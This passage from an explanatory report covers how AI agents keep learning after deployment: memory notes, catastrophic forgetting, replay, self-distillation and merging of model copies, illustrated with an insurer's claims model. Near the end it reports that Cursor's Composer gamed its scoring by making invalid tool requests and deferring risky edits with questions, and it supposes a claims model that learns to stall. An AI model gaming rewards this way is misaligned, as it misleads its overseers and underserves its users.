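An agent can save a wrong lesson. In IBM's tests, the agent drew the same rule from many separate jobs: to read a long list from an app, keep requesting pages until one has fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app sent only 5 items at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page and missed the rest. Jayaram and colleagues had counted how often the agent reached each lesson, but a wrong lesson can also recur often, and they corrected this one by hand.

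Wrong entries are hard to find because they look like evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) altered values in a model's memory. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the false values remained, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the altered record. Without feedback, the model detected no error in two thirds of cases.

Deleting a wrong rule may not get rid of it, because an agent that has followed the rule may derive it again from its records of doing so, as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They tried keeping the records but writing new guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. On simulated household chores, one weaker model succeeded 54.7% of the time this way, compared with 26.7% when it saved the guidance. For a stronger model the difference was much smaller, 96.0% against 92.7%. This method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because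 the agent can still pick up the error from old records.

Some lessons go out of date. If the haulage company changes its accounting system and starts to prefer a single invoice, the old note will cause the mistake it used to prevent. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes agents that act on an old memory even when the correct information is in their context. Outdated notes stay in a memory store until someone removes them, whereas people forget even useful things when they stop using them.

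A store that only grows also becomes harder to search. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes a conversational system that held 675 entries but retrieved only five at a time. Its accuracy fell from about 70% to 58% as conversations passed 100 turns, and agents repeated approaches that had already failed. In *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026), an agent completed 75% of household tasks with relevant entries but only 58% with random entries from the same store. Giving the model every entry avoids the search but uses more tokens, because the software resends the notes at every step. For DeepSeek, the full set of 191 guidelines used 78% more tokens per task.

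Finally, a store of saved notes can stop working without anyone noticing, which *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) calls "silent memory death". IBM's first test of memory in its assistant CUGA found no significant effect over 50 tasks. The team later discovered that a fault had kept the software from saving any new lessons. After they fixed it, one model's success rate rose from 87.8% to 93.2% with a full set of notes. Jayaram and colleagues now recommend checking that the number of entries grows.

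## Writing experience back into the weights

A note about the haulage company's invoices helps only if a later instance finds it. If training put the rule into the weights, every session would start with it, and there would be one fewer entry in the memory store to search and update. Training might also teach skills that nobody can write down. But training for one customer can make the model work less well for all the others.

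### How a new lesson erases an old one

A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose the insurer wants to score how urgently a water-damage claim needs repairs. A score of 2 means "start now", and 0 means "wait for the surveyor". The model calculates

urgency = a × water + b × pipe

where "water" is 1 if there is water in the house and "pipe" is 1 if a pipe has burst. Engineers first train the model on burst pipes. Both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, so training settles on a = 1 and b = 1.

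Next they train it on flooded cellars, where water is 1, pipe is 0 and the right answer is 0. The model outputs 1, so training lowers a to 0, while b stays the same because it has no effect on these claims. The model now gets every cellar right, but it scores a burst pipe at 1 instead of 2, so a family with water coming through the ceiling has to wait for a surveyor.

The weights a = 0 and b = 2 would handle both kinds of claim, so the model had enough capacity for both lessons. But nothing in the cellar claims indicates that b should rise.

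According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 were the first to demonstrate catastrophic forgetting. They trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, and even a little training on the second set made the networks forget much of the first.

Language models can also get worse at old tasks after training on new ones. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a small model that turns plain-language requests into settings for computer systems. After training on new kinds of request, it made mistakes on the old ones, leaving out required clauses and inventing names for settings that didn't exist.

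### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also get worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from forgetting. A network that forgets loses old knowledge when new data arrives, while one that lacks plasticity keeps outdated knowledge and adapts slowly. A claims handler with the first problem would learn the new rules but no longer remember the old ones, and one with the second would still be unable to use the new form after a month of training.

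Either forgetting old skills or failing to learn new ones can easily be reduced by making the other worse. A model with frozen weights never forgets, but it doesn't learn either. It would get full marks on a test that only checks old skills, so a good test of continual learning has to measure both retention and new learning.

### Replaying earlier material

The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. In the two-weight model, a burst-pipe claim after the cellar training scores 1 instead of 2, so training raises each weight by half, to a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. The next cellar claim brings a back to 0. Another burst-pipe claim raises each weight by a quarter, and another cellar claim returns a to 0. After several rounds, b is close to 2 and a is close to 0, a solution that training on cellar claims alone couldn't reach.

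Replay nearly eliminated forgetting in the small model that wrote computer settings, but the operator had to store old examples. Privacy concerns may prevent this, and an insurer may have to delete claims after some years. Replay also uses part of every training run on material the model has already seen.

A less obvious weakness is that replay protects only what the sample covers. *Replay on Demand* (2026) measures how much worse the model now predicts some old text than the original model did, and sets the amount of replay accordingly. The method can't react to forgetting that doesn't show up in the available text. If the insurer's old examples contain no letters in Polish, the model could get worse at Polish without triggering any more replay.

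Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe how this misled them in *In-Cell Learning*. They replayed Wikipedia text while teaching a model new facts, and the updated model predicted other Wikipedia text better than before. In an earlier draft, they took this as a real benefit of their method. But the model had become worse at predicting passages from LAMBADA, a separate test. In a later experiment, its perplexity on those passages, a measure of how badly it predicts them, rose from about 29 to 46 with Wikipedia replay, but only to about 35 when the replayed text came from other sources.

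They also found that the sample should change during training. When they repeated one fixed sample 24 times, the model memorized it, and its perplexity on test text rose from 24.6 to 172. Drawing fresh text for each pass avoided this.

Over a long series of tasks, replay may only delay forgetting. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) tests many combinations of remedies on long sequences of questions and answers. One of the better combinations used replay, merging and self-distillation. It scored 99.5% on new tasks as it learned them, but by the end its average over all the tasks was 23.2%. Replay and merging without self-distillation ended at 16.6%.

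### When the old data is gone

If nobody kept the old examples, the model may be able to generate substitutes. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a frozen copy of the earlier model generates the replay text. Each passage starts with a marker for the collection of text it should resemble, and the copy generates the rest. This avoids storing old records, but the copy can only draw on what the earlier model had learned and may seldom produce rare cases.

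Bosch, the German engineering company, has tried a related idea in its factories. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, write that manufacturers often can't store old data for retraining because there is too much of it, or because company rules or computer systems don't allow it. Their method, ReCL, uses a mathematical regularity in how training shapes a network to reconstruct examples from the network's own weights, then mixes these with the new data. They report large gains in two tests, one on records from a high-volume precision-machining process, where the network helps predict when machines need maintenance, and one on a stream of live machine data. The result shows that forgetting is a practical problem in industry. But these networks work with sensor readings rather than language, so it doesn't show that the method would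 work for a model that handles claims.

Another Bosch system avoids the problem by keeping new knowledge outside the weights. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves past faults and repairs from a graph, a store of linked facts. By April 2026 it had given 10,664 answers on an active production line. Users flagged 529 of them, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 (3.75% of all answers) were wrong. Nobody checked the other answers, so the true error rate could be higher. When the graph has no record of a fault, staff can add it without retraining.

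Some newer methods need no old examples, real or reconstructed. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) tests one called DeltaHippo on a series of text-classification tasks. A model with eight billion weights averaged 41.3% across all the tasks after ordinary training on one after another, and 76.8% with DeltaHippo, although training could still change the whole network. An older method with a replay buffer and averaged copies of the model scored about 45% on the same dataset. This is a big improvement, but classifying text is a much narrower job than handling a claim.

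### Changing fewer weights, or changing them less

Another way to protect old skills is to limit what training may change. One method estimates how much each weight mattered to earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones. In the two-weight model, both weights matter to burst pipes, so a strong penalty would keep the weight *a* near 1 and the model would never learn about cellars, while a weak penalty would let it forget about burst pipes. A version called online EWC did badly in the tests of long sequences. It learned each task less well, at 89.2%, and ended with an average of 4.5%.

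Training only an adapter also leaves the original weights unchanged. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) reports that earlier research found adapters learn less than full training but forget less. It adds that most research on forgetting assumes a stream of labeled tasks. A claims office has no such labels, because customers don't say when they are starting a new task.

A more radical option is to give each body of knowledge its own adapter. *Microfitting* (2026) proposes this for companies whose staff keep asking about the same policies, plans and spreadsheets. The system writes its own practice material for each document, trains an adapter on it in advance, and uses the adapter's performance to improve the next round of material. Because the adapters are separate, a new one can't overwrite an old one. But the software has to choose the right adapter for each question, and a question about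 how two policies interact may need both. Nor does this approach make the underlying model any better at the company's field, such as insurance.

Training more gently is sometimes enough to limit forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) compares settings for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Some settings produced similar gains on the new task but very different amounts of forgetting. Low learning rates, which change the weights only slightly at each step, caused little forgetting, while aggressive settings could cause catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually choose the settings that score best on the new task, but getting the last bit of improvement there can make the model much worse at other tasks. Some of the alarming results about fine-tuning may therefore be partly due to the aggressive settings researchers used.

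### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored attempts. An insurer could reward the model when a claim closes without a complaint, though the model might then learn to overpay.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning because it changes relatively few weights and tends to keep the model's probabilities closer to what they were. A model that learns from its own attempts can keep most of its habits and strengthen the ones that worked. If it learns from someone else's examples, it also has to imitate their wording, and each of those extra changes can disrupt something useful it had already learned.

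Patel makes a similar point in his 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay. A person gets better at a job by remembering the few things that will help her next time, not by memorizing everything that happened each day. The simplest way to train a model on a week's work would be to have it predict every word of the transcript, which is more like memorizing everything.

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score, and one score for a long job doesn't show which of a hundred steps was wrong. Some popular methods also compare several attempts at the same task, which isn't possible with a real customer's claim.

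### Distilling a session into the weights

On-policy self-distillation tries to combine the speed of learning in context with the lasting storage of the weights. The same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the session's context, including everything the manager explained during the week. "On-policy" means that the training uses answers the student wrote.

1. The student attempts a task without the session's context.
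2. At each token of the student's answer, the software calculates the probabilities the student gave to every possible next token.
3. It calculates what the teacher would have predicted at the same point, given the same partial answer plus the context.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If x is the task, c is the session's context and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the student's answer, training minimizes

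L = Σₜ D[ p(next token | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), p(next token | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first set comes from the student and the second from the teacher.

Suppose the builder who padded an earlier estimate sends another, and the student begins its response with "For this estimate, we should". For the next word, the student might give "pay" a probability of 70% and "reduce" 10%. The teacher has the manager's correction in its input, so it gives "pay" 5% and "reduce" 90%. Training will change the student's probabilities a good deal here. The two models probably give almost the same probabilities for the words "For this estimate", so those words cause little change.

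Patel sees two advantages over reinforcement learning. Nobody has to build a way to score the outcome, and the student gets a correction at every token instead of one score at the end. But the method can pass on only what the teacher learned from its context. If the manager was wrong about the builder, or the model misunderstood her, training will put the error into the weights, where it is much harder to find and delete than in a note.

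Patel also describes a problem with long tasks. If the student makes an early mistake, the rest of its answer follows from that mistake. The teacher's advice then isn't much use, because the teacher would never have taken that path. Trajectory-Refined Distillation addresses this by having the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onward. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that self-distillation, too, can cause severe forgetting when developers push for the highest score on the new task.

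More speculatively, Patel suggests that a model could practise on simulations it builds from its experience, which he calls dreaming. His example is EfficientZero, which could probably beat a novice human after each had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game. For every step it played in the real game, it played dozens in simulation. But an Atari game is far easier to simulate than a town's builders, garages and claimants, and practising on a bad simulation would ingrain the wrong lessons.

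### Weight updates against in-context learning

CLaaS ("continual learning as a service") tests several of these ideas on a working agent. The software records the agent's attempts and their scores in a replay buffer. While the agent works, a second process trains an adapter on random samples from the buffer and loads each new version into the running model. Reusing old attempts gets more learning out of each one. With one of the reinforcement learning methods, keeping attempts for up to 25 updates helped, but keeping them for 50 made training unstable because the model had changed considerably since producing them.

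Fallah and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, 100 scenarios in which it had to obey several complicated rules. A second model played a user who tried to talk Qwen into breaking them, and changed tactics as Qwen improved. This attacker cut the untrained Qwen's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%.

They divided the scenarios into five blocks of 20, saved a version of the model after each block, and tested every version on all five. This gave them two main measures:

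- Forward transfer is the average success rate on blocks the model hasn't reached yet. It shows whether a lesson helps with new cases.
- Forgetting is the drop from a version's best score on a block, at or after the time the model learned it, to the final version's score. If the best was 80% and the final version scores 74%, forgetting is 6 points. The reported figure averages this over the first four blocks.

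| | Forward transfer | Forgetting (points) | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| In-context learning | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

These are averages of nine runs, so the large gap between self-distillation and in-context learning is probably not luck. Self-distillation had some advantage over the two reinforcement learning methods because it used written feedback, while they used numerical scores.

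In-context learning did slightly worse than no learning at all, perhaps because a small model makes poor use of long examples. A stronger model might have done much better. All 100 scenarios exercised the same general skill, resisting pressure to break rules, which favors training because each scenario is practice for the others. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that records in the context helped more than weight updates did, but their tasks depended on the details of one project or database. The forgetting score covers only earlier scenarios of the same kind, so it doesn't show whether the model got worse at arithmetic or French.

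### Six updates in a row

Liu and colleagues tracked what a model gained and lost over a series of updates. Their method relies on how developers compress models. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 levels, with a scale shared by neighbouring weights. If any value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, training can move a weight from 0.20 to 0.23 without changing the rounded file. Liu and colleagues keep every change inside such an interval, so an operator can subtract the update and recover the original model exactly. The updated model still behaves differently, so it needs new tests.

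In one experiment, a model with 1.7 billion weights learned six sets of 500 facts, one set after another. In one version, half of the training material for each new set came from earlier sets. The other version had no such replay.

| | No replay of earlier facts | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Retention of the first set after five later updates | 19.3% | 84.8% |
| Facts recalled from the first set just after learning it | 54.8% | 54.8% |
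| Facts recalled from the sixth set just after learning it | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| Average recall of all six sets at the end | 12.6% | 31.0% |

Retention is the share of the facts the model first learned that it can still recall at the end. The model learned 54.8% of the first set, so 84.8% retention means it could still recall about 46% of that set. Without replay, it could recall about 11%. Training on all 3,000 facts at once gave 61.2% recall, so replay got the model about halfway to that level.

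Replay did much less for new learning, which fell by about two thirds in both versions. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model with eight billion weights, where they combined replay with an occasional step called consolidation. This step rounds the updated weights to make a new stored file and gives later updates more room. Retention ended at 94.0% for the first set and no lower for any other. But the share of a new set that the model could recall right after training fell from 76.1% for the first set (about 380 of 500 facts) to 37.6% for the sixth (about 190). In a second run, it fell from 81.8% to 44.7%.

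Retention alone would be misleading. One set had a retention of 119% because the model had learned less than half of it at first and picked up more during later replay.

Much of this loss of plasticity seems to come from the method itself. The formula that keeps each weight inside its interval responds less and less as the weight approaches the edge. Over six updates without replay or consolidation, the share of changes very close to their limit rose from 0.28% to 2.38%, although an average of 40% of the original room for change remained. When Liu and colleagues let every weight use its full interval throughout, new learning still fell by half. Ordinary training has no such limits, so these figures don't show how quickly an ordinary model would lose plasticity.

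The facts also came from one generator and had the same style, which makes the test easier than learning in a real office, where the work itself changes. Even so, the larger model's general abilities declined. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a short passage, fell from 67.7% to 54.0%, with most of the drop coming with the first update. Its scores on three other tests fell by 3 to 5 points.

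Their results also show how much the wording of training material matters. In one experiment, a model studied a software library from bare lists of functions and their inputs. It memorized the lists, but correctly answered only 2.7% of questions about the order of the inputs. When the material also described the order in ordinary sentences, this rose to 31%. In another experiment, models learned about new drugs from sentences that always put the drug or its ingredient before the disease. Asked which drug treats a given disease, they were right only 4 to 8% of the time. Adding one sentence per drug in the other direction largely solved the problem in three Qwen models, with 1.7, four and eight billion weights, but apparently not in the four other models Liu and colleagues tested.

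A model that has the sentence in its context window can usually use it in either direction. But training the insurer's model on the manager's remark, "This builder pads his estimates," might not be enough for it to answer "Which builders should we watch?" A person or another model may need to rewrite the remark in several ways before training.

### Whether a cure is close

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group. He made the claim in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton finds it odd that the field needs the phrase "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual.

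Sutton and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their argument resembles Hayek's about planners, and it counts against Patel's hope that models could learn enough from simulations.

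Continual backprop finds units that contribute little to the network and resets a few of them at a time to random values, so the network always has some units that can still learn. It most directly treats loss of plasticity. In the insurer's two-weight model, a fresh unit might help with the cellar claims, but it wouldn't by itself stop training from lowering the weight a. Sutton may also have in mind using a measure of each unit's usefulness to keep training from changing the useful ones. Until someone shows this working in a large language model, "totally curable" is better read as an expert's prediction than as a result.

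*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a different reason for optimism. Models already have enormous knowledge in their weights and learn quickly within a session, so the main thing missing is a way to write what they learn in a session into the weights. If someone finds a good one, existing models could improve abruptly. The essay cites two designs from the same group at Google as early versions of such a method.

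The first, Titans, adds a memory module whose own weights change as the model reads. Surprising input causes a larger update, and older memories gradually fade. The module has a fixed size, whereas the KV cache grows with every token. On a test that scatters facts through very long texts, a fine-tuned version stayed above 90% accuracy with a million tokens. The largest version had only 760 million weights.

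The second, Nested Learning, divides a network into parts that update at different speeds. The fast parts pick up new information, while the slower ones retain longer-lasting knowledge. In one experiment, a model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material, from text in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost the first language when it started on the second. With three levels of memory, it did nearly as well as when it had learned only one language. For some experiments, the Google researchers converted an existing Llama model with eight billion weights to the new design, but the largest model they built from scratch had 1.3 billion.

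These results make a breakthrough more plausible, but they cover a sequence of only two languages. The tests of long sequences are a better guide to ten years of claims, and in those tests even one of the better combinations of methods lost most of what it had learned. Sholto Douglas's prediction of a satisfying solution during 2026 also looks doubtful, since the leading work agents still relied on saved notes in October.

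Cost could slow adoption even after the learning problem is solved. One set of weights can serve many customers at once only if it stays the same for all of them. In the Nested Learning design, almost every weight can change during a session, so a hundred offices that learned separately could end up with a hundred different models to store and run. According to the essay, some companies might still pay for a model that had absorbed their code, documents and internal messages, since they already pay over $200,000 for a single senior engineer. But the essay's forecast is that the first uses will be ones where a developer can compute updates offline and share them among many users, which would reduce the cost of lessons that everyone needs.

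## Combining what many copies have learned

Suppose the insurer finds a safe way to train its model overnight on the day's claims, and each of its hundred offices trains its own copy. The next morning the firm has a hundred slightly different sets of weights. The river office's copy has learned about flooded cellars, one on the coast has learned how salt damages roof fixings, and one in the capital has learned a lot about burglary.

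The firm could choose the copy that scores best and send its weights to every office. That only requires copying a file, but it discards what the other ninety-nine learned. If the capital's copy scores best, the river office loses its lesson about cellars and gets one about burglary that it seldom needs. Leaving each office with its own copy keeps all the lessons but shares none of them. For every office to benefit from every lesson, the firm has to combine them. A shared store of notes can do this for anything a copy can write down. Lessons in the weights are harder to combine, because learning different lessons changed many of the same numbers in each copy.

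### Hinton's argument for sharing weights

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks digital systems have an enormous advantage in combining what many copies have learned. His argument in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* starts from the fact that digital computers can run exactly the same model on different hardware. In a brain, or in an analog computer built to work like one, what the system learns depends on the quirks of its particular hardware and dies with it. Such a system can pass on its knowledge only by getting a younger system to imitate what it does, and Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

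Identical digital agents have a faster way to share what they learn. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton explaining the process to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Thousands of copies can each study a different set of data and work out how their own weights should change to absorb it. They then share these changes, and every copy applies the average. If they have a trillion connections, they exchange something like a trillion bits.

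He compares this with speech, in which a sentence contains only about 100 bits, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks. By those figures, a single exchange between copies carries as much information as ten billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every three seconds, day and night, would need about 950 years to say them all. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton says that averaging makes copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". He gives this as one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

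This correctly describes how developers train large models. They put the same weights on many groups of chips and give each group different text. After every step, the software averages the changes, and all the groups continue from identical weights. A step usually takes seconds, so the copies have no time to diverge. The insurer's copies would work separately for a day, or perhaps a year, and averaging may not work as well after so long.

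### Why a trillion bits is not a trillion bits of knowledge

The number of bits the copies exchange depends on the size of the model, not on how much they learned. If a hundred copies spent the day on routine claims and learned only that one builder pads his estimates, they would still exchange a trillion bits. If they all learned the same thing, each would still send it separately.

The size of an update limits how much knowledge it can contain. Liu and colleagues taught models new facts by moving each weight only within its rounding interval, and found that this limit was about 100,000 times what the models had learned. If the same were true of Hinton's trillion bits, the copies would be exchanging about ten million bits of knowledge, or 100,000 sentences. A person could say that much in 83 hours, or about two working weeks. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the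 factor carries over to other methods or larger models. Sharing two weeks of conversation in one exchange would still be a big advantage, though much smaller than the nine centuries of conversation implied by the full trillion bits.

Counting bits also understates how much speech can convey. "Check that builder's invoices" is a very short message, but it can save the firm thousands because the listener already knows what builders and invoices are. For the copies, the count covers only what they send, and some of what each one learned may no longer work after averaging. The useful measure is therefore how well the combined model does the jobs the separate copies had learned to do.

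### Pooling the experience and training one model

The most dependable way to combine what copies learn is for the developer to train one model on records of every copy's work, rather than combine the copies' weights. The insurer would use its river, coastal and burglary claims in a single training run, aiming to find weights that suit all three.

Cursor Tab, the model that learns from which edits programmers accept, works this way. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor, the company that makes it, scores its suggestions. Programmers find bad suggestions distracting, so the model has to learn when to stay silent. Suppose the developers want it to make a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can give it 0.75 points for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and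 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero only when p is more than 25%. The real scoring is more complicated, because it also takes account of the length of the suggestion and whether the model could jump to another place in the code. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these scores.

This kind of training requires attempts made by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to see how people respond. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes between an hour and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before. Most of the improvement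 seems to have come from leaving out suggestions people didn't want.

This is a real case of a model learning within hours from an enormous number of separate uses, which no human organization could match. It works partly because accepting an edit means much the same thing everywhere, so more than 400 million requests a day can all contribute to one score.

Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into scores, updates all the weights and checks the new version for serious faults before release. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains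 are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

Pooling also exposes every copy to the same flaws in the scoring. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to one of its tools. Composer then learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed both problems and changed the scoring. If the insurer scored its model on how few customers complained about a decision, all hundred copies might learn to put off decisions by asking for more documents.

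Pooling still does little for local knowledge, such as the lessons in one builder's six estimates a year. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which suggests they don't expect one pooled model to suit everyone. The developer also needs access to the records, which customers or the law may not allow.

### Averaging small changes often

Federated learning avoids collecting the records. A central computer sends the same weights to every office. Each office trains its copy for a short time on its own claims and sends back only the changes to the weights. The central computer averages the changes, adds the result to the shared weights and sends out the updated weights for the next round. This is close to what Hinton describes, although each office may take many training steps between averages.

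The copies have to meet often because the damage from averaging can grow quickly as they move apart. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a standard mathematical limit for two models that have each finished learning their own material:

extra error of the average ≤ (L / 8) × d²

Here d is the distance between the two sets of weights, L measures how sharply the error can curve as the weights change, and the extra error is measured relative to the mean error of the two models. If the copies drift twice as far apart before averaging, the upper limit on the extra error is four times as high, though the actual extra error may be much smaller.

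Frequent averaging requires the offices to keep exchanging updates, each at least as large as an adapter and possibly as large as the model itself. Every office also receives the same weights at the start of each round, so none can build up its own specialised version unless it keeps a separate adapter or a store of notes.

### Merging finished updates

The insurer might prefer to let its copies work separately for months and combine them once at the end. The usual formula for merging is

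w = w₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ(wᵢ − w₀)

where w₀ is the weights all the copies started with, wᵢ is the weights of copy i after it has learned, and λᵢ is how much of that copy's change to keep. For two copies with λ = 0.5 each, this is the ordinary average. No further training is needed for the arithmetic, which takes very little computing.

Copies of a model can be merged by averaging their weights because they all started from the same weights. The order of units within a network's layer is arbitrary, so if two firms train their own models from scratch, the seventh unit in one might respond to fire damage while the seventh in the other responds to French. Averaging the two would mix up unrelated things, and Song and Zheng report that it typically ruins the result even when both models are good. In copies of one model, corresponding units start out doing the same job, and a little further training mostly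 preserves this. Two people's knowledge can't be merged this way because their brains have no matching set of connections to average.

But a shared start doesn't prevent conflicts, as the two-weight model from the previous section shows. The model scores a burst pipe as a + b and a flooded cellar as a. The correct scores are 2 and 0. Suppose the original weights are a = 1 and b = 0, so the model gives every water claim a score of 1. One office trains its copy only on burst pipes, which raises both weights by 0.5. Another trains its copy only on flooded cellars, which lowers a by 1 and leaves b unchanged. Each copy now scores its own kind of claim correctly.

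| | a | b | Burst pipe (should be 2) | Flooded cellar (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy trained on burst pipes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Copy trained on cellars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two copies | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| TIES merge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Twenty rounds of federated averaging | 0.04 | 1.91 | 1.95 | 0.04 |
| One model trained on both | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

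The average gives a burst pipe a score of 1, the same score the original model gave before either office had learned anything. Researchers call it interference when one learned update damages another because both are combined in the same weights.

TIES, a popular merging rule, tries to reduce interference. Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging*, describe its three steps, which give it its name (Trim, Elect Sign and Merge):

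1. Trim. For each copy, keep only the largest changes, perhaps the top 20%, and cancel the rest. Small changes are often unimportant to that copy but can still get in the way of another's.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, decide whether to raise or lower it, by comparing the total of the increases with the total of the decreases.
3. Merge. Average only the changes that go in the chosen direction.

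The example has no small changes for TIES to trim. One copy increased the weight a by 0.5 and the other decreased it by 1, so TIES keeps only the larger change, and a falls to 0. Only the burst-pipe copy changed b, so its increase of 0.5 stays. The merged model gets cellars exactly right, but it scores a burst pipe at 0.5, which is less accurate than the original model's score.

Choosing between these two updates could not have produced the right answer, which needs b = 2, because neither office moved b that far. Training on both kinds of claim does produce it, and so does federated averaging over enough rounds. When both offices start again from the averaged weights, burst-pipe claims still score too low, so that office's training raises b further, while the cellar office's training keeps lowering a. After ten rounds a burst pipe scores about 1.75 and a cellar 0.18, and after twenty they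 score 1.95 and 0.04. Real models have billions of weights and many ways to store a lesson, so their updates don't always conflict this badly, but sometimes the conflict can't be resolved.

### Where merging works

Dmonte and colleagues started with a version of Llama with eight billion weights and trained separate adapters to do the same job in English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. They merged the five adapters and compared the result with one model trained on all five languages together. Simply adding the adapters gave irrelevant output, so they used TIES and related methods.

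The best merged model scored practically the same as the model trained on all the data at summarizing text (0.836 against 0.835) and answering common-sense questions (0.800 against 0.795). Merging did worse at judging whether text was positive or negative (0.724 against 0.750), and nearly all of that loss was in English.

The main benefit came when one language needed an update. Retraining everything cost $119.70, while retraining only the English adapter and merging again cost $31.50, because the other four adapters could be reused. In a second test on the company's own data, updating Japanese cost $645 instead of $1,717. Merging saved almost no money the first time, since each language still needed training once.

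The $31.50 update was for the positive-or-negative task, where merging had done worst. It raised the English score from 0.651 to 0.684, but training on all the languages together had reached 0.759 without the extra examples, so the saving on this task came with a loss of quality. Merging looks better on the company's own data. In every language except Japanese, the merged model invented examples about as often as the fully trained one or less often, and the update improved the Japanese results too.

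Lessons about different languages may be unusually easy to merge, because the text shows which lesson applies. Japanese and German sentences, for example, are easy to tell apart. The insurer's offices all write about claims in the same language and on the same forms, so the text may not show which office's lesson applies.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, studied how much each additional model contributes. They trained nine specialists from the same starting model, in five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They then merged different combinations of them, with four merging rules and starting models of between half a billion and 72 billion weights. Across 10,866 merged models, the average error closely followed

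error = floor + A / (k + b)

where k is the number of models merged, b is a small correction, and the floor and A depend mainly on the size of the starting model. If we ignore b, merging two models instead of using one gives half of all the improvement that merging can ever give. Five models give 80% of it and ten give 90%. In the experiments most of the gain had indeed arrived by about the fifth or sixth model. Larger models merged better and the choice of rule mattered less for them. The results came close to those of training one model on all the subjects, for a negligible amount of computing.

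This is encouraging for general skill, but Wang and colleagues' explanation of the curve is less encouraging for local knowledge. Each specialist's update has a part that all of them share and a part unique to it. Averaging keeps the shared part, while the unique parts increasingly cancel out as k grows. If the unique parts are mostly accidents, such as an odd run of claims in one office, the firm is better off without them. But only one office learned the lesson about cellars near the river, and an equal average of a hundred copies keeps only 1% of the change unique to that office. The average error over all offices could keep falling while the river office lost almost everything its copy had learned about the town.

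### When updates interfere

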